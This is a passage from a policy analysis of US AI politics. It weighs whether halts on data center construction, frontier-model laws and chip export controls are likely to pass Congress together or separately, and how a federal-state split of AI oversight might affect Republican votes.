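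So far the two agendas have advanced together in politicians' platforms but not in law. States and towns have stopped data center construction, while the main state laws on frontier models require little more than disclosure. Congress has enacted neither a halt to data centers nor binding rules for models. Masley's argument is hard to test before January because the minority party can propose everything at once, while the majority must decide what to bring to a vote. New York has done both, but it passed its frontier model law before it halted data centers, so its record is not evidence of whether a halt reduces interest in later rules.

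Masley's exception combines a national halt with chip export controls, and the controls are also moving ahead separately. After a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China, House leaders of both parties supported adding them to the annual defense bill. Congress could therefore pass the controls without the halt.

In November the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle AI risks of national and international scope and leave states free to govern AI in the areas they already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Under that division, catastrophic risk would fall mainly to the federal government, while states and counties would still handle local disputes such as those over data center noise.

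This division would also make it easier to find Republican votes for a model bill. Cruz, who fought hardest for the moratorium on state AI laws, now hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. He would be less likely to vote for a bill that also stopped data centers. Many of the groups that signed the June letter would oppose a bill that gave him the preemption he wants.
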